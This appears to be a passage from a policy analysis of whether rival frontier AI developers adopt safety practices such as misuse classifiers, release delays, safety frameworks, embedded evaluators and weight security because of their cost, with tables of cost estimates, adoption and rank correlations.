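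A developer that cares less about these risks acts because others press it to, so its choices depend on who is pressing. Employees who might quit know the systems, so they can ask for effective measures and check that they happen. Outside assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience, and governments have to focus on what they can verify. Cost still matters, but Redwood Research thinks other factors may matter more, including how easy a demand is to understand and which groups like it.

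For example, suppose one practice would cost Larkfield $20 million a year and make a serious accident 2 percentage points less likely, but only engineers can understand it. A second would cost $50 million a year, reduce the risk by half a percentage point and produce a public report. The first practice buys ten times as much safety per dollar, but Larkfield might still choose the second if it is mainly worried about a hostile legislative committee.

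Habit could also matter. A company with a team and software for release tests may keep running them without asking whether they are still worth the money, and may put off a better practice that fits none of its existing teams. Redwood Research similarly argues that, for the few employees who push cheap measures through, the relevant cost may depend largely on what is convenient within the company's structure.

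### Predictors that compete with cost

These accounts suggest six other features of a practice that might predict adoption better than its cost.

- **Visibility.** Outsiders can reward or criticise only what they can see. They notice a delayed release but not a change to the training data.
- **Customer demand.** Developers should adopt what buyers ask for, even if it is expensive to build, because the sales pay for it.
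- **Legal duty.** A law that binds every rival removes the fear of being undercut. A promise without penalties doesn't. Gan makes this point about the White House accord on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which also leaves each company free to choose its speed.
- **Recent incidents.** An accident makes a danger harder to dismiss. If incidents drive adoption, new practices should appear in the weeks after one, whatever they cost.
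- **Ease of copying.** A rival can reuse a published classifier design at little cost, but it can't quickly copy a secure data centre.
- **Sales lost by a lone adopter.** A practice can be cheap to run and still drive customers to a competitor. If this loss is what matters, developers should adopt such practices together or not at all.

The features that might explain adoption overlap. Legislators tend to require things they can inspect, for instance, so a practice that spread after a new law may have been visible as well as compulsory. Comparing practices of similar cost and visibility helps to separate the effects of these features. If two practices are both expensive and visible, but only the one that customers wanted has spread, demand is the likelier explanation.

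### What each account predicts

Here, a practice is expensive if its net cost to the developer considering it is more than about 1 per cent of revenue, and visible if outsiders can check it without that developer's help. The table shows whether each account predicts that rivals will adopt the practice.

| Account | Expensive, visible | Expensive, hidden | Cheap, visible | Cheap, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
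| Simple race | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Race in which rivals respond | Yes, if each expects the others to follow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safety per unit of usefulness | Only if it buys a lot of safety | Only if it buys a lot of safety | Yes, if it works | Yes, if it works |
| Outside pressure | Yes, if the pressure is strong | No | Yes | No |
| Staff conviction | Yes, if staff insist | Yes, if staff insist | Yes | Yes |
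| Habit | Only if already routine | Only if already routine | If it fits existing routines | If it fits existing routines |

Cheap, visible practices are a poor test of whether cost decides adoption, because nearly every account predicts that they will spread. A long release delay is expensive and visible, so it distinguishes the simple race explanation from the outside pressure explanation. If rivals copy the delay, cost alone didn't decide adoption. An expensive, hidden practice, such as giving safety a large share of research compute, earns a company no public credit, and a rival that skips it is unlikely to be caught. Its adoption would be good evidence that someone inside the company believed in it.

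Training on text about well-behaved AI systems may be an example of a safety practice that reduces capability only slightly and is hidden from outsiders. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added invented documents of this kind to the training text of small research models, making up about 1 per cent of the total. The share of test questions on which the models chose the harmful action fell from 45 to 9 per cent, while their average score on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. A frontier developer might not consider a 4-point loss small, and the loss could differ in a much larger model. If it proved small, developers that weigh safety against usefulness should adopt the method, while those that respond only to outside pressure would have no reason to.

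The relevant cost is the one at the time of the decision, because a developer that uses a practice also has a reason to make it cheaper. Anthropic's newer classifiers have an overhead of 1 per cent, but it first adopted a version with a much higher overhead, and doing so may have helped to bring the overhead down. The 1 per cent figure alone therefore doesn't show that developers adopt classifiers because they cost little.

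Hidden practices also leave little public evidence. If a rival has disclosed nothing about a practice, outsiders don't know whether it has adopted it. Recording the missing information as a refusal would make visibility look like a better predictor of adoption than it is.

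## Which practices rivals adopted, compared with their cost

The table shows which of five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) use each practice. A company counts as using a practice only if there is public evidence that it does. Promises and weaker versions are in a separate column. A company missing from a row may use the practice without having disclosed it.

Costs are rough annual figures for a developer of Anthropic's size. They are shown as a share of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, unless the table gives another basis.

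| Practice | Cost and grade | Who began | In operation | Promised, or weaker version | Reversal | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reports | Under 0.005%, guessed | Anthropic, by February 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google report on single models | None known | Anthropic's own framework |
| Safety frameworks | Under 0.01%, guessed | Anthropic, September 2023 | All five | – | Anthropic, Google and xAI weakened promises | Seoul summit pledge, EU and Californian law |
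| Embedded evaluators | About 0.01%, guessed | Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI (narrower access) | Google, Meta and xAI promised an outside auditor or evaluator | OpenAI gave less access than it had pledged | Hugging Face break-in, White House accord |
| Outside testing | About 0.03%, guessed | Unclear | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google and Meta promised it in 2023 | xAI weakened its promise in 2025 | Agreements with governments |
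| Weight security | 0.1–0.6%, guessed | Unclear | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google, Meta and xAI, in their frameworks | None known | Fear of commercial theft |
| Misuse classifiers | 0.4% now, 3% with the 2025 design, guessed | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Meta and xAI list similar measures | Anthropic narrowed some filters in 2026 | Tests for bioweapon risk |
| Ownership bans | 0.6–0.9% of the following year's revenue, inferred at best | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic | None known | None known | National security, fear of distillation |
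| Required data retention | 1.1%, guessed | Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic | None known; OpenAI kept zero retention | Anthropic partly reversed it in September 2026 | Attacks spread over many requests |
| Delayed releases or training | 0.5–1.9% for six weeks, guessed | OpenAI, before March 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Most frameworks set conditions for halting | Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge | Accidents involving AI agents |
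| Trusted access | Depends on the alternative | OpenAI on paper by 2025, Anthropic in use by April 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Unclear | None known | Models' growing skill at hacking |

The figure for outside testing assumes four releases a year at $5 million each. The figure for weight security assumes that an ordinary software company would have done half of Anthropic's 2026 security work anyway. The classifier figures combine computing costs with sales lost to blocked requests.

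### Costly practices that spread

Developers adopted misuse classifiers when they cost more to run than they do now. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Its published design at that time added about a quarter to the cost of running the model. By November, OpenAI and Google had also strengthened their safeguards, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*. Anthropic didn't publish the design that adds only 1 per cent until 2026, so that design can't have persuaded OpenAI and Google to strengthen their safeguards.

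The label "costly" therefore fits Anthropic, and it probably fits OpenAI, whose policy checks used up to 16 per cent of compute in some launches. It is doubtful for Google. Bengio and colleagues mention deployment controls and real-time monitoring but don't explain how Google's worked or how much compute they used, and the probes that Google later described use very little.

The three companies may also have been responding mainly to the same danger at about the same time, rather than to one another. Each acted because its own tests could no longer rule out that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon.

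The practice of restricting access to hacking capabilities also spread. OpenAI's safety framework already listed access for vetted users as a safeguard before Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's most powerful hacking tools in a similar way. But this practice may not be costly. Both companies considered these capabilities too dangerous for general release, so the fair comparison is with selling them to no one, and restricted access is profitable by that measure.

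Delays are the best example of a costly practice that several developers adopted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back models or training in 2026, and their rivals could see it. A developer that cared only about beating its rivals would have gone ahead. However, most of these delays followed accidents with AI agents, so some of the lost time may have been ordinary quality control.

### Costly practices that did not spread

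No rival is known to have copied Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers or its data-retention rule. Both rules send customers to competitors, and OpenAI advertised its zero-retention terms while Anthropic's retention rule was still in force.

Required retention and a six-week delay have similar estimated costs, and outsiders can easily see both, but rivals adopted only delays. One difference is that the accidents of 2026 gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to slow down in the same few months. OpenAI had no comparable reason to require retention, and it could win customers by refusing to do so.

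Rivals could remove this advantage by adopting such a rule together, but that might be illegal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists output restrictions and market division among the antitrust concerns that cooperation on safety could raise. An agreement among developers to refuse the same customers could plausibly raise either concern. Felstead adds that even the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating, and that Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on this in 2024.

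### What the published frameworks leave out

Safety frameworks are the practice in the table that rivals have most clearly adopted. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one, including all five covered here. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that six of the companies that had promised one, including the French developer Mistral, still had none.

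Publishing a framework costs little, but the contents vary a great deal. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The score for each criterion could range from 0 per cent, if the framework never mentioned it, to 100 per cent, if the treatment was exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may"). The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four areas that counted equally. Two other people then reviewed the scores.

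Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI's at 33, Meta's at 21, Google's at 20 and xAI's at 16. The scores are based only on the text of each framework, so a company with good safety practices but a vague document scores badly.

The researchers then built an imaginary company that had the best score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion.

| Area | Typical company (median) | Best practice combined | Gap in points |
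|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** | **36** |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap in governance exists because AI developers haven't adopted practices that banks and nuclear plants have long used, such as risk committees, risk officers and auditors. In risk analysis, good methods may not exist yet.

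Some of the gap between the typical and combined scores comes from the method. If each of twelve companies adopted a random fifth of all possible measures, the typical company would score 20 per cent, but together the companies would cover about 93 per cent of the measures (1 − 0.8^12). A large gap can appear even if all the companies try equally hard but choose different measures. This effect does not explain the contrast between governance and risk analysis, because their typical scores are similar and only the combined score is much lower for risk analysis.

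On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five also holds the top score. Such companies may find it easy to make ambitious promises because their models are less likely to require them to act on those promises. G42, an Emirati company, does well on governance, and the researchers disclose that their organisation helped write G42's framework.

### Whether the missing measures are really cheap

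Only Anthropic's framework describes an executive in charge of risk in any detail. Seven of the twelve frameworks, including OpenAI's and Meta's, don't mention internal audits of risk management. If a risk officer and five staff cost $1 million each a year and ten auditors cost $500,000 each, the total would be $11 million a year. That is less than 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, so a large developer could easily afford both teams.

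However, a risk officer with real authority will sometimes delay a release. The lower estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay works out to about $55 million a week, five times the cost of the officer and the auditors together. Managers who resist the appointment may be thinking of the cost of a delay.

The missing disclosures about risk analysis are even more doubtful. No company states what probability of a catastrophe of a given size it would consider unacceptable, and none sets a firm numerical target for its safeguards, such as stopping 99 per cent of jailbreaks. Publishing a target costs almost nothing, but missing it could delay a release. If a target had a one in ten chance each year of causing a six-week delay, its expected cost would be $33 million to $130 million. California's law also allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its own framework, which gives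 companies another reason to stay vague.

The risk officer and the auditors require little direct spending, but it isn't clear that binding numerical targets are cheap. Every company also scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, even though making that promise costs no money. A company that made it would lose control over bad news, and the table's cost estimates would not include that loss.

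Large companies with long experience of ordinary audits didn't do much better. Microsoft scored 25 per cent on governance and Amazon scored 21 per cent. They may have the relevant staff but not have described them in these documents. If they don't have such staff, inexperience is very unlikely to be the reason.

### Weight security and the promises of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined an older set of eight commitments that sixteen companies had made to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two people scored every answer separately, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

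On average, the sixteen companies assessed could show that they had done 53 per cent of what they had promised. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Meta 67. xAI wasn't one of the sixteen.

Weight security came last, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. Anthropic alone described a programme to detect threats from insiders. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but this doesn't fit its other figures. With eleven companies at zero and three at 67 per cent, Google and Amazon would both need about 83 per cent, more than the three that the paper names as the highest scorers.)

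The study can't establish that weight security came last because it is expensive. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how they did it, and publishing too much would help a thief. Some of the sixteen companies mostly don't build models. Meta gave away the weights of what were then its best-known models, so it had little reason to guard them.

METR found promises about weight security in eleven of the twelve frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that the best framework described its security in more detail than any framework described its safeguards against misuse. One would expect both findings if companies were happy to promise security but reluctant to show it. The 2024 evidence is also out of date for Anthropic and OpenAI, which both made large security efforts in 2026.

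Paying outsiders who report flaws is a better example, from the same study, of a cheap practice that failed to spread. Such schemes work only if people know about them, so companies have no reason to keep them secret. Yet the average score for them was only 34 per cent, and eight companies scored zero. By contrast, every company described what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

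### The withdrawn pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't good enough. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Because the reason directly concerns rivals, this is the best documented case of a developer weakening a practice because of competition. It resembles Jensen and colleagues' model, in which developers accept expensive safety when they have a large lead and resist it when the race is close.

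The old promise already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Stelling and colleagues gave it only half marks as a commitment to halt, the same score as OpenAI, Meta and xAI. They also credited Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which other companies hadn't done when they weakened their own promises.

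After withdrawing the pledge in February, Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer and announced a six-week delay in November. Pausing is now voluntary, though, so outsiders have less basis for complaint if Anthropic chooses not to.

Anthropic had earlier dropped a promise that would have cost less to keep. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of protection by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete reported that when Claude Opus 4 was released in May 2025, the detailed tests meant to warn that the fourth level was near were still missing. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that it had defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. Designing the tests would have cost very little compared with a pause, so cost is a poor explanation for their absence, though the company may have been short of time.

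Google and xAI also weakened their frameworks during 2025. One of Google's thresholds had been AI research going about twice as fast as in 2020–2024. Google changed this to research "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also began to consider competitors' actions when judging whether a risk was acceptable. xAI dropped its commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" throughout. Its draft had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, omitted the capability thresholds.

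Stelling and colleagues point out that the changes at Google and xAI may not reflect what happens inside the companies. But the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta now include provisions for judging a danger relative to what other models can already do, or to how careful other developers are. These provisions have spread further than most of the practices in the table. If each company relaxes its standards when another does, a single careless developer could lower the standard for all of them.

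### Embedded evaluators

OpenAI quickly followed Anthropic in pledging to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the promise on 12 September 2026. Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed posts on the subject by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Google's AI laboratory. It asked that evaluators have full control over what they write.

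At the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed the White House accord. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An auditor who visits once a year would satisfy that wording, so Google, Meta and xAI don't yet count as having promised or adopted embedded evaluators.

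In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that METR will publish its results and that SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is also working as an evaluator.

OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, but on narrower terms. When approached by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four groups can read the company's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look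 independent at all*, 2026). Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role looks more like ordinary contract work.

OpenAI answers that no standards exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The evaluators also have some protection. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine. According to thezvi, Apollo can also report when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said.

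OpenAI adopted a weaker version, and money doesn't explain why it is weaker, since six evaluators cost about the same whether or not they can read internal messages. OpenAI probably had other reasons to act when it did. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* connects the programme with the Hugging Face break-in, a lawsuit that California filed against the company that week, and the accord, which OpenAI itself cites. It is also debatable which company went first, because two METR staff and another researcher spent six days inside OpenAI after the break-in and before Anthropic made its pledge.

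### Comparing the two rankings

If cost decided adoption, the cheapest practices in the table would be the most widely used. A rank correlation between cost and adoption tests this. It would be −1 if cheaper practices had always spread further than more expensive ones, 0 if cost and adoption were unrelated, and +1 if more expensive practices had always spread further.

This comparison leaves out trusted access because its cost may be negative. The other nine practices, in the table's order, go from risk reports, which cost the least, to delays, which cost the most, with weight security and classifiers tied. Frameworks are in operation at five developers. Classifiers and delays are each in operation at three, outside testing, weight security and embedded evaluators each at two, and risk reports, ownership bans and retention each at one.

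The entries for classifiers and risk reports are especially doubtful. Classifiers would be the most expensive practice in the list if ranked by the 2025 design, which is closer to what Anthropic faced when it adopted them. OpenAI and Google publish safety reports on individual models, which are narrower than Anthropic's reports on the whole company. A more generous count would include them, raising the number of developers with risk reports from one to three.

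| How the cases are coded | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| As in the table | −0.07 |
| Classifiers ranked by the 2025 design | +0.15 |
| Reports on single models count as risk reports | −0.45 |
| Both changes | −0.23 |

As first coded, cost has almost no correlation with adoption. Recording OpenAI's embedded evaluators as an unkept promise makes costly practices look slightly more popular (+0.03). Leaving out delays instead gives −0.33, which moderately supports the idea that rivals adopt cheaper practices more readily. With only nine practices, though, the correlation would fall between about −0.7 and +0.7 95% of the time even if cost and adoption were unrelated. Cost doesn't strongly predict adoption under any of these codings, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

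The nine cases are also not fully independent. Anthropic began at least five of the practices, and its framework calls for several of them. Laws and accidents often affected all the developers at once. For example, the EU's code of practice and California's law both require frameworks, though many companies published theirs before either applied. When a practice spreads for such a reason, we can infer little about what the companies would have done otherwise.

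Missing evidence distorts the adoption ranking. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually arrange outside testing through private contracts and can influence what gets published. Google has probably had more outside testing than the table records, and almost nothing is known about practices inside xAI. If Google were rated higher on outside testing and weight security, those two practices would look more widely adopted, and neither is among the most expensive.

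A practice can also become cheaper because developers adopt it, as happened with classifiers, and Anthropic's redesign of data retention may be another example. A rival that adopts retention next year could choose the version in which customers store their own data, which should lose far fewer sales than the original rule. The record would then show that the rival had copied an expensive practice, even though the version it adopted cost little.

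Finally, the table includes only practices that at least one developer tried. It omits the strictest protection for model weights, which no company is known to have reached, and a year-long pause. If developers rejected such measures because of their cost, the table leaves out the practices that cost affected most.
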